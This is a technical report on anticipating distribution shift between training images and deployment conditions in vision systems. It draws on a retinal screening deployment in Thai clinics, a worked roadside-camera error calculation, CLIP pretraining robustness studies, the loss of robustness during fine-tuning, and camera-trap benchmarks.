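# Anticipating distribution shift between training images and deployment conditions in vision systems

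## How training images and deployment conditions can differ

A vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs a label, such as a disease grade, an animal's species or a pedestrian's outline. Developers train it on labelled images taken at particular places and times with particular cameras, then use it where some of these differ. *Distribution shift* is any difference between training and deployment in the probabilities of images and labels. The *deployment conditions* are the places, seasons, weather, light, cameras, viewpoints and objects present when the system is used, and a *condition* is one describable circumstance of an image, such as night, snow or a half-hidden object. Engineers can measure a shift once a system is running. This report is about the harder task of anticipating it, if possible before anyone has taken a training image.

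Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, was accurate on archived photographs but rejected many of those taken in clinics. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. It caught 96.8% of the images that showed disease serious enough for referral, while local human graders caught 73.4%, and it correctly passed 95.6% of the rest. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the system in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system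 rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease.

The 2019 accuracy figures exclude such photographs. The grader, the system or both judged 4,595 of the 29,943 archived images ungradable, about 15%, and the researchers conceded that excluding them may have inflated the result. In the preprint, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) wrote that they had already assumed 20% of images would be ungradable when they calculated how many patients to enrol. That figure is close to the clinics' rejection rate.

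The diagnoses were accurate, but the weak point was an assumption about what photographs the system would receive. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and measured 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease, about the same as the specialists who re-read the images. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explained that Google had by then also changed the procedure for ungradable images, so that eye specialists reviewed them alongside the patient's records and patients were no longer referred automatically.

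### What a held-out test set measures

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. The retinal network took photographs of 779 by 779 pixels and returned a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each grade of disease. Engineers trained it on photographs whose grade was already known, using an algorithm that gradually adjusted the network's millions of internal numbers, or parameters, to bring its outputs closer to the known grades. Thresholds on the confidence scores turned them into a decision.

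A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training images, so developers judge it on a *held-out test set*: images from the same collection that they set aside before training. Write f for the model, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label and L for the loss, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test result is an average over n images:

error = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

As n grows, this average approaches the model's expected error, but only for images drawn from the distribution that supplied the test set. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state formally that the training and test distributions must be equal for the measured risk to stand in for the true one. Researchers call the training data the *source* and the deployment data the *target*, and a held-out test set is a sample of the source.

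Suppose no image in the collection shows snow. A random tenth of the collection shows no snow either, and no term in the sum depends on what the model does with it. Two models that agree everywhere else, one perfect on snow and the other hopeless, get the same score. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. (How much error the missing snow adds is a calculation for the next section.)

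Discarding images from a dataset has the same effect as never taking them. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting dataset whose makers throw away illegible characters, which removes more examples of the characters people often write unclearly. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) points out that clinicians had removed poor-quality retinal images before a test that predates the Thai study. In that test, Google's algorithm reached 97.5% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases caught) and 93.4% specificity (the share of healthy cases passed).

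### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability of encountering an image x with label y. It factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Below, pₛ is the source distribution and pₜ is the target distribution.

**Covariate shift** means that the images change but the right answer for any given image does not: pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The causes it lists include cameras that start to blur, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and training data that omit situations too costly or dangerous to photograph.

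Covariate shift can cause errors even though p(y|x) stays the same, because a real model has fitted p(y|x) only where it had training images. Elsewhere it extrapolates, sometimes from a *spurious cue*, a feature such as a background that predicts the label in the source but not reliably in deployment. A model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would stay optimal under the shift.

**Label shift** means that the proportions of the labels change but the images within each label look the same, so pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y) but pₛ(x|y) = pₜ(x|y). In the Thai regions, for example, 31.7% of images from region 1 showed disease serious enough for referral, compared with 6.0% from region 3. If the system had its overall sensitivity and specificity in both regions, about 91% of the images it flagged in region 1 would be truly diseased, compared with about 58% in region 3. A much larger proportion of its referrals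 in region 3 would therefore be healthy people, even though the model was no worse at recognising disease there.

**Concept shift** means that the right answer for the same image changes (pₛ(y|x) ≠ pₜ(y|x)). Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues note that a programme with few ophthalmologists may refer only severe cases, while a richer one refers milder disease too. The same photograph of a moderately damaged retina then has the label "refer" in one country and "do not refer" in another, and nothing in the image indicates which label applies. Tamang and colleagues prefer the term *semantic shift* and also use it for new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

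Actual deployments mix these kinds of shift. The system's sensitivity ranged from 89.3% to 99.3% across the Thai regions, whose photographs came from cameras by at least six manufacturers. If the regions differed by label shift alone, sensitivity would be the same in each, apart from chance.

### Rare conditions and absent ones

A condition that is rare in the training images poses a different problem from one that is absent. If it appears in one image in a thousand, a held-out set of 10,000 images will contain about ten examples. If the model gets three of the ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on that condition runs from about 7% to 65%. This estimate is poor but enough to alert a developer, and the obvious remedy is to collect more such images. If snow is ten times as common in the target as in the source, the developer can also count each snowy test image ten times.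 This reweighting is impossible when the source has no snowy images.

A *coverage gap* is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that occurs in deployment but not in the training images. Combinations matter because a collection can have many night images and many snow images but none of snow at night.

Whether a developer needs to close a gap between training images and deployment conditions depends on the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the written statement of the conditions under which it is designed to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector has to read a rare European sign even if the training set has only a handful of images of it, because the sign is within the ODD. If it encounters a Chinese sign, it only needs to detect that the sign is outside its ODD. They distinguish both cases from a sign that the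 training images show adequately but that the model failed to learn because of its training settings. A held-out test has a fair chance of catching that last failure because images of the sign are available for testing.

### Telling datasets apart

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, is the best-known demonstration that image datasets differ. They trained a classifier to identify which of twelve popular datasets an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did much better than the one-in-twelve accuracy expected if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world. They also trained object recognisers on one dataset and tested them on others, and performance fell every time. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports that the two best datasets scored 0.58 on Torralba and Efros's scale, where any value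 below 1 meant a loss from training on a different dataset.

Networks can tell apart collections of millions of web images, as they could the small datasets of 2011. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both image-text pairs from the web). With a million training images from each, a modern network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing gives 33.3%. They then tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six, and accuracy passed 80% in 16. The four exceptions all include both DataComp and LAION, the two collections built from the same web crawl, so a shared origin seems to make images harder to separate. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. With enough images, the network could no longer learn to tell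 these apart, which rules out simple memorisation as the explanation for the main result.

Researchers disagree about what the network had learned. Twenty human experts scored only 45.4% on the three-way task, while a tiny network of 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) took this gap as a sign that the useful clues were invisible to people and had little to do with content. The datasets' images typically differ in resolution, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces of the original resolution. Networks could still identify the dataset when the researchers replaced the photographs with computer-generated patterns that had no content. When the researchers grouped real images by content, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

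The resolution finding is convincing. The grouping result is weaker evidence that the contents are alike. A clustering algorithm separates images by whatever varies most, such as beaches from dogs, so it could fail to distinguish two datasets that have the same subjects in different proportions. The dispute also matters less for deployment than it might seem, because a resolution trace is itself a difference between source and target, which may affect a model's predictions. Neither experiment measures whether the difference reduces accuracy on the model's intended task.

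### What a developer knows at each stage

Methods for anticipating shift differ mostly in the information they require about the target, which developers get in stages. *Metadata* are recorded facts about an image, such as its time, place, weather or camera. Developers can often get them for the target from weather records or equipment lists before any target images exist. *Pilot images* are a small sample taken under deployment conditions before the main collection.

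| What the developer has | Questions open to an answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the deployment only | Which conditions should we expect? Which does our collection lack? | How often each occurs; how much accuracy it costs |
| Metadata | How often do recorded conditions and their combinations occur in source and target? | Anything nobody recorded, such as blur; the model's errors |
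| Unlabelled pilot images | Do the images differ from the training images? How many does the model reject? | Whether its answers are right; concept shift |
| Labelled pilot images | How accurate is the model here? Has the mix or meaning of labels changed? | Conditions the pilot missed; precise error rates for rare ones |
| Live use | What fails, how often, and what happens to people as a result? | Errors that nobody checks |

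Tamang and colleagues sort the techniques for repairing a model in a similar way: transfer learning needs labelled target images, domain adaptation needs only unlabelled ones, and domain generalization uses no target images. Anticipating shift has to start with the information at the top of the table, which is the easiest to get but the least useful for judging accuracy.

A pilot study can miss rare conditions. If none of 300 independent images shows fog, fog could still occur in up to 1% of deployment images, at 95% confidence. Images from one *site* (a single camera location or place of collection) resemble one another, so 300 photographs from one clinic provide less information than 300 independent ones.

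A few hundred photographs taken by the nurses in their own rooms would have given a usable estimate of the Thai rejection rate without labels or live patients, because the network already returned a score for image quality. A description of the clinics might have exposed the problem sooner. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, lists the lack of screening rooms suited to high-quality images among the causes, and argues that observing clinics should have shaped the system before deployment. A site visit would also have revealed the slow internet connections, which delayed screening and which no pilot image could show. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic got through ten of them in the first two hours.

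## How a missing condition turns into errors

Suppose every deployment image shows exactly one condition c from a list. Let q(c) be the share of deployment images that show it, and R(c) the model's error rate on those images. The overall error rate is then

R = Σ q(c) R(c)

By the law of total expectation, the average loss over all images is the sum of the average losses R(c) within each condition c, each weighted by how often the condition occurs. A held-out test instead measures Σ p(c) R(c), where p(c) is the condition's share of the collected images.

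In an invented example, a roadside camera's software reports whether a vehicle is in view. It is wrong on 4% of images taken on clear days, 10% on clear nights and 40% in snow. Its developers collected their images during a mild autumn.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of test images | Adds to test error | Share of deployment images | Adds to deployed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4% | 90% | 3.6 points | 60% | 2.4 points |
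| Clear night | 10% | 10% | 1.0 point | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Snow | 40% | 0% | 0 | 15% | 6.0 points |
| All | | 100% | **4.6%** | 100% | **10.9%** |

The deployed error is more than twice the measured one, although the model is exactly as good in each condition as it was on the day of the test. Snow makes up 15% of the deployment images and 55% of the errors. What a missing condition adds to the total is the product q(c)R(c), so a condition in one image per thousand can add at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the model fails on every such image. (Where some errors are much worse than others, the loss can be a cost instead of a count, and a rare condition can then dominate the sum.)

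Before collecting any images of snow, the developers can get its share from weather records, but they can't estimate R(snow). Because R(snow) is an error rate, it must lie between 0 and 1, so the deployed error lies between 4.9% and 19.9%. This interval is 15 points wide because snow's share is 15%. Narrowing it requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast error can grow with the distance between two datasets.

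Even the interval relies on the assumption that R(c) is the same in the test and in deployment. If the test images of clear nights came from a lit street and half the deployed cameras face unlit roads, "clear night" covers two conditions with different error rates. A finer list of conditions makes the assumption more plausible, but it leaves fewer test images for each condition and more conditions with none.

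### What reweighting can correct

The developers can correct for night without collecting more images. They multiply each test image's loss by the density ratio w(c) = q(c)/p(c), which is 60/90 ≈ 0.67 for clear days and 25/10 = 2.5 for clear nights. The reweighted contributions are 2.4 and 2.5 points, the same as in deployment.

The ratio for snow is 15/0, which is undefined. Replacing the zero with a tiny number does not help, because the test set has no snowy images to weight. The developers could divide the 4.9 points by the 85% of deployment images that their test covers, which gives 5.8%. That is the correct error rate for deployment without snow, but it is little more than half the true error rate across all deployment images.

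The same limit applies image by image. The identity behind reweighting is

Eₜ[L] = Eₛ[(pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)) L]

and it holds only if pₛ(x) is above zero wherever pₜ(x) is. Tamang and colleagues list this kind of overlap among the assumptions of domain adaptation. Weighting the training images instead of the test images runs into the same zero.

Reweighting test images to match deployment becomes unreliable well before a condition is missing from the test set. Suppose snow appears in 15% of deployment images but only one in a thousand test images. Each snow image then gets a weight of 150, and a test set of 1,000 images contains about one of them. Snow adds 15 percentage points to the estimated error rate if the model gets that image wrong, and nothing if it gets it right. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted images would give the same precision, falls from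 1,000 to about 40.

### What a network does with unfamiliar images

R(snow) depends on what the network computes when an image is unlike its training images. An image network has layers of units, each of which outputs a large number when some pattern is present, such as the dark line of shadow beneath a car, and little or nothing otherwise. For each label, the last layer multiplies these outputs by learned weights and adds them up. Snow hides shadows and lane markings, so the units that respond to them output little and the total for "vehicle" drops.

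There is some evidence that networks recognise an unknown object mostly by the absence of familiar features rather than by detecting new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) credits this *familiarity hypothesis* to Dietterich and Guyer (2022). In one of its experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had to reject pictures from other datasets. They did this less well when the researchers had shrunk the whole picture to 32 by 32 pixels than when they had cropped it. This fits the hypothesis, because a shrunken picture keeps more of its familiar overall structure. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that training gives small weights to features that do not help to separate the known classes, which suppresses information that could have exposed an unknown one. Its detector worked best when it used the features both before and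 after this suppression. These experiments tested unfamiliar objects, but the argument also applies to weather. A feature that responds to falling snow could never have lowered the roadside network's training loss, so nothing in training would have preserved it.

When few features respond, the output tends towards a default. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often converge on a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and this constant is often close to the best prediction possible without the image. For a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss, that prediction matches the label frequencies in the training data. If 95% of the roadside training images showed an empty road, the default in heavy snow would be "no vehicle" at 95% confidence. The camera would miss vehicles and raise few false alarms, and the problem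 would not show in its confidence scores.

Confidence can also stay high for a geometric reason. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), so the whole network is a piecewise linear function. If an input x is multiplied by an increasing number α, it eventually reaches a final linear piece, where the score for each label k has the form aₖα + bₖ. The gap between the two highest scores then grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, pushes the top label's probability towards 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always become highly confident far from their data. Pixel values have a maximum, so photographs can't move infinitely far from the data. For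 images, the paper's special training procedure lowered confidence far from the data while keeping the error on the original task about the same as with standard training.

The two results are compatible because one describes a mathematical limit and the other a frequent tendency on realistic data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* also cites earlier work by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, enough that confidence can be used to detect those inputs surprisingly well. A fall in average confidence after the first snowfall is therefore worth investigating, but high confidence on a particular snowy image is poor evidence that the answer is right.

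A network also has to learn which changes to ignore. It is *invariant* to a change if its output stays the same, and it learns most invariances from training images that vary in that way. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Nine of these models scored between 85% and 91% on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Turning the pictures upside down lowered the scores by 10.3 points on average, and mirroring them left to right lowered them by 6.9. The researchers interpret this as a strong reliance on the usual orientation of pictures. Some of the loss may instead occur because a flip changes the correct answer to questions about what is on the left or at the top.

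Results from Saxena and colleagues show that people cannot judge which conditions will cause the most errors by how bad the images look. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles neighbouring pixels but leaves the picture easy to recognise, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drop was 34 points, for one model on images with a resizing artefact. Only three of the 42 graded distortions, even at full strength, lowered scores more on average than turning the picture upside down, and none of the three was simulated snow, fog, frost or rain. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models cut an image into small square patches, and darkening preserves the pattern within a patch while scrambling destroys it, but they did not test that explanation. All the models were openly released and had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so the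 figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Snow hides things, so a network would still make some errors in snow however many snowy images it had trained on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) separated errors due to unfamiliarity with a distortion from errors due to the information the distortion removes. It tested six artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of tiny pictures. A large network that sorted undistorted photographs into 16 categories with 99.8% accuracy correctly sorted 24.6% of the stickered photographs and 45.2% of the mosaics. After further training on about 336,000 distorted images, it reached 67.4% and 80.6%.

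At least 43 of the 75 points of error under stickers came from a lack of training on such images, and at most 33 came from information the stickers had destroyed. The researchers warn that the retrained network probably relied on spurious cues specific to each distortion, so 43 may be too high. Adding training images of a condition can reduce only the first kind of error. To address the rest, developers need a better camera, another sensor, or a rule against operating the system in that condition.

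### How conditions go missing by chance

Some conditions are missing only because nobody happened to be there to photograph them. If a condition occurs in a share π of images and the developers take n independent ones, the probability that they miss it entirely is

P(missed) = (1 − π)ⁿ

With π = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, the earlier figure for fog in pilot images.

Weather is not independent across images taken on the same day, so the probability of missing a weather condition depends on the number of days of collection. If it snows on 1% of days and collection lasts 30 days, the probability of missing snow is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%, whether the developer takes ten images a day or a thousand. A developer who took a thousand a day and treated all 30,000 images as independent would calculate a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹. Reducing the true probability to 5% would take 299 days of collection.

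That calculation assumes that snowy days are scattered at random through the year. They actually cluster, so the timing of a collection matters as much as its length. If all the snowy days fall within a 90-day winter, it snows on about 4% of winter days. Thirty days of collection in winter would then have about a 29% chance of missing snow, and thirty days in summer would be certain to miss it.

The exponent in the probability of missing a condition is the number of independent draws at the level where the condition varies, which for some conditions is the site. Suppose 5% of roadside cameras face the setting sun. If a developer collects images from ten randomly chosen sites, the probability that none of them has such a camera is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, even after a full year at each site. This is why camera-trap and satellite benchmarks hold out whole cameras or years instead of random images, and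 why a collection budget is often better spent on extra days and sites than on extra images per day.

Rare conditions also add up. Suppose twenty conditions each occur on 1% of days, and never two on the same day. A 30-day collection will on average miss about fifteen of them, and those fifteen together take up about 15% of deployment days. That is as large a share as snow had in the roadside example, although no single condition looks worth a special trip to collect images.

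### What broad pretraining changes

Most developers now take a vision model already trained on a very large collection, usually from the web (*pretraining*), and adapt it to their own task (*fine-tuning*). The pretraining data may include a condition that the task's own images lack, such as snow, in which case R(snow) could be much lower than the developer's own collection would suggest.

The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP can classify pictures without task-specific training (*zero-shot*) by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Until then, researchers had mostly trained models on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand labelled classes. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test images, while CLIP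 models lose about 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. More accurate models tend to do better on shifted images too, so they measured *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy would reach:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

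Here β is a curve fitted to many ImageNet models. To test whether learning from language made CLIP robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same photographs. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

The reverse experiment used a broad image collection with hardly any language. One network learned from 15 million Flickr images without their captions, and then from class names that a simple text search found in about a tenth of the captions. It averaged 18.8% accuracy on the shifted test sets, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with all the captions. The wording of the test phrases and CLIP's loss function made little or no difference, and earlier work had already ruled out the number of images,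 which left the variety of the training images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

Training on varied web images might help because the model learns features general enough to work in conditions it has never seen, or because the images already include the test conditions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) at first found evidence for general features. They combined ImageNet with about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, then removed 8.3 million images so that no remaining image was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet, with similar ImageNet accuracy, would have scored about 14%.

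A year later the same group largely reversed that conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned collection, over 11 million images, still consisted of sketches, paintings, clip art and other renditions. The group built a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. CLIP trained on these scored 17.8% on renditions, whereas CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.8% and barely changed accuracy on photographs. The accuracy ratio between photograph-only and mixed training was stable from 4 million images to 57 million, so a larger collection did not make up for the missing renditions.

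The 2023 experiment reduced the share of renditions in training, and the 2024 experiment brought it close to zero. Accuracy fell far more in the 2024 experiment, as one would expect if a few million examples of a condition are enough for a model to handle it but accuracy suffers when there are none.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much each kind of exposure helps. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus different mixtures of drawing styles, with training sets of comparable size, and tested each model on sketches of the same classes.

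| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other drawing styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of unrelated classes only | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Variety alone closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between never seeing a sketch and seeing sketches of the right classes, so models generalise to absent conditions, but only partly. Partial coverage could even be slightly worse than none (28.1% against 30.1%). Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes it had seen sketched. A developer whose only snow images show snowploughs might create the same problem.

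Generalisation failed almost completely for Quick, Draw! doodles, which are much cruder than sketches. The model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but 1.7% from classes it had seen only in other styles. The network units that mattered for doodles overlapped less with those that mattered for other styles, so training on photographs of dogs, for example, did little to help the model recognise doodles of dogs.

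Sketches only stand in for deployment conditions, and web data is much more likely to include ordinary weather than an unusual style. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the distortions in ImageNet-C, a popular robustness test with simulated noise, blur, snow and fog, and easily found similar images. Models may therefore score well on that test because they saw such images in training. Li and colleagues designed their own six distortions to be rare even on the web, and the best model they tested still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. That is good evidence of real generalisation, although the task had only 16 categories and a model can use background pixels that people ignore.

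For the roadside camera, the pretraining data almost certainly contain snow, but they may contain very few images of snow taken at night by a low-resolution camera on a pole, which is what the system will have to handle. The choice of pretraining data also matters. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on two different collections and found that neither was always more robust across visual factors such as shape and pattern. It proposes counting how many images in a candidate training set show each factor, so that developers can spot likely weaknesses before training.

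Current pretrained models are still sensitive even to very common image changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. Each model turns an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that other software uses for tasks such as classification. The edits generally shifted the embeddings, and accuracy on the later tasks fell. The size of the shift could predict the effect on accuracy, which is useful to developers because they can measure the shift without labels.

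### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness that pretraining supplied. It adjusts the network to reduce Σ p(c)R(c) over the developer's own images, where p(snow) is 0, just as in the held-out test. The training algorithm will therefore make a parameter change that helps slightly on clear days even if it ruins features that worked in snow. A held-out test from the same collection then shows an improvement.

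Fang et al. cite a 2021 study by Andreassen et al. in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) still treats it as an established fact. Its method avoids the problem by leaving the pretrained model unchanged and learning only a short addition to the text input. Other methods keep the original parameters fixed and train a small *adapter* on top.

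Another remedy is to average the two models. If θ₀ are the pretrained parameters and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the developer uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) credits this method to Wortsman and colleagues (2022) and reports that it gave CLIP a good balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on shifted images. Choosing α well is harder for the roadside developers, since their own test images would favour whichever value works best without snow.

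A third group of methods adds a penalty during fine-tuning for moving away from the pretrained model. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, compared several of these and found that none preserved robustness reliably across different versions of CLIP. They argue that the existing penalties constrain the wrong thing, such as the parameters or the internal features, when what matters is the model's output on unfamiliar images. Their own method minimises

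loss = task loss + λ₁ · mean |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where f₀ is the pretrained model, x̃ is a randomly altered copy of training image x, and KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The first penalty keeps the new model's answers on altered images close to the old model's answers, and the second keeps its answers on original and altered images close to each other. Yuan and colleagues report improvements on all four CLIP versions they tried. The altered copies come from automatic edits such as rotation and colour changes, however, so the method protects behaviour in snow only to the extent that those edits exercise the same features.

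*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (November 2026) still described keeping a model robust through fine-tuning as an open challenge, though much of the paper is about deliberate attacks. Developers can check for lost robustness before deployment by running the pretrained and fine-tuned models on a few hundred labelled snow images from another dataset. If the fine-tuned model is less accurate, fine-tuning has made it worse on snow, a loss their own test set could not measure.

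## Season, weather, light and place

The roadside developers could look up how often it snows, but they had no way to know the error rate in snow. Researchers have measured how much performance drops under some real changes of season, weather, light and place by keeping images from whole cameras, years or countries out of training. Other evidence comes from 2026, when robotaxis encountered smoke, floods and darkness on public roads, but the official records rarely establish whether missing training images were to blame.

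### What each change does to the pixels

Snow on the ground replaces many textures with one and hides kerbs, lane markings and low plants. It also brightens the scene so much that a camera with automatic exposure will darken the picture and lose detail in dark objects such as tyres. Flakes falling close to the lens appear as pale blobs or streaks that can hide a distant car.

Leaf fall changes the background of an image without changing the subject. A wildlife camera that faced dense foliage in July may look through bare branches at a hillside in December. The sun is also lower in winter, which lengthens shadows. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan(e), where e is the sun's angle above the horizon, so a ten-metre building casts a shadow of about 6 metres when the sun is at 60° and 37 metres when it is at 15°. In satellite images, the same building can therefore have a much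 longer shadow in January than in June.

Fog lowers contrast with distance. A standard approximation for the brightness I of a pixel is

I = J e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The difference between two objects at the same distance shrinks by the factor e^(−βd). With β = 0.03 per metre, a car 25 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast with the road, a car at 50 metres keeps 22%, and a car at 100 metres keeps 5%. A detector's error rate in fog thus depends heavily on how far away the objects are, and "fog" may be too coarse a condition to plan with. Smoke and dust act in a similar way but are patchier. (Programs that add artificial fog to clear photographs use the same formula.)

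Night adds noise, because light arrives as photons at random moments. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. If an object differs from its background by a fraction c and covers m pixels, it stands out from the noise by a factor of roughly

c√(Nm)

If a grey animal is 5% brighter than the road, the difference is five times the noise in a single pixel in daylight, with 10,000 photons per pixel. At night, with 100 photons per pixel, the animal has to cover 100 pixels to stand out as clearly. At twice the distance, it covers only 25 pixels, and the difference is only 2.5 times the noise. These figures are optimistic because real cameras add electronic noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the picture, because a car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Headlights and a low sun cause the opposite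 problem, glare, in which pixels reach their maximum value and detail behind the light is lost.

A move to a new site can change the background, the camera's height and angle, the usual distance to the subject and the mix of objects, all at once.

More training images will help with some of these changes much more than with others. Dense fog, darkness and glare destroy information, as the stickers did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Leaf fall and a new site leave most of the subject's pixels intact, so errors there should come mainly from what the network learned. This makes wildlife cameras a fairly clean test of how a network is affected by places missing from its training images.

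### Animals at new cameras

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when heat or movement triggers it. Ecologists put out hundreds of them and use vision models to sort the pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from some camera traps in the American Southwest, then tested them on pictures from the same cameras and from new ones. The error rate at the new cameras was more than double the rate at the original cameras.

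*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made this a standard test. It contains ten datasets, each divided so that the test measures a change developers face in practice. Its version of iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset, has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, labelled with 182 species. The training set contains 129,809 photographs from 243 of the cameras, and the main test set contains 42,791 from 48 others.

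A standard network had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from unseen cameras. Scores varied by only about 1.4 points between repeated training runs, so this variation does not explain the 16-point gap. Macro F1 is the average over species of 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of photographs given a species' label that really show that species, and R (recall) is the share of the species' photographs that the model labels correctly. Rare species therefore count as much as common ones.

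Unfamiliar backgrounds are only part of the reason performance drops at new cameras. Koh and colleagues list illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative numbers of each animal among the things that vary between cameras. A change in the relative numbers is label shift, which can lower a species' F1 even if the model recognises that species as well as before. The test cameras are probably no harder on average than the training cameras, because the researchers divided them at random.

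Koh and colleagues also tried three methods of training on images from the 243 cameras that use each camera's identity to encourage the network to learn what stays constant about a coyote. CORAL, which penalises differences between cameras in the statistics of the network's features, raised the score on unseen cameras from 31.0 to 32.8. Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, lowered it to 23.9, and IRM lowered it to 15.1.

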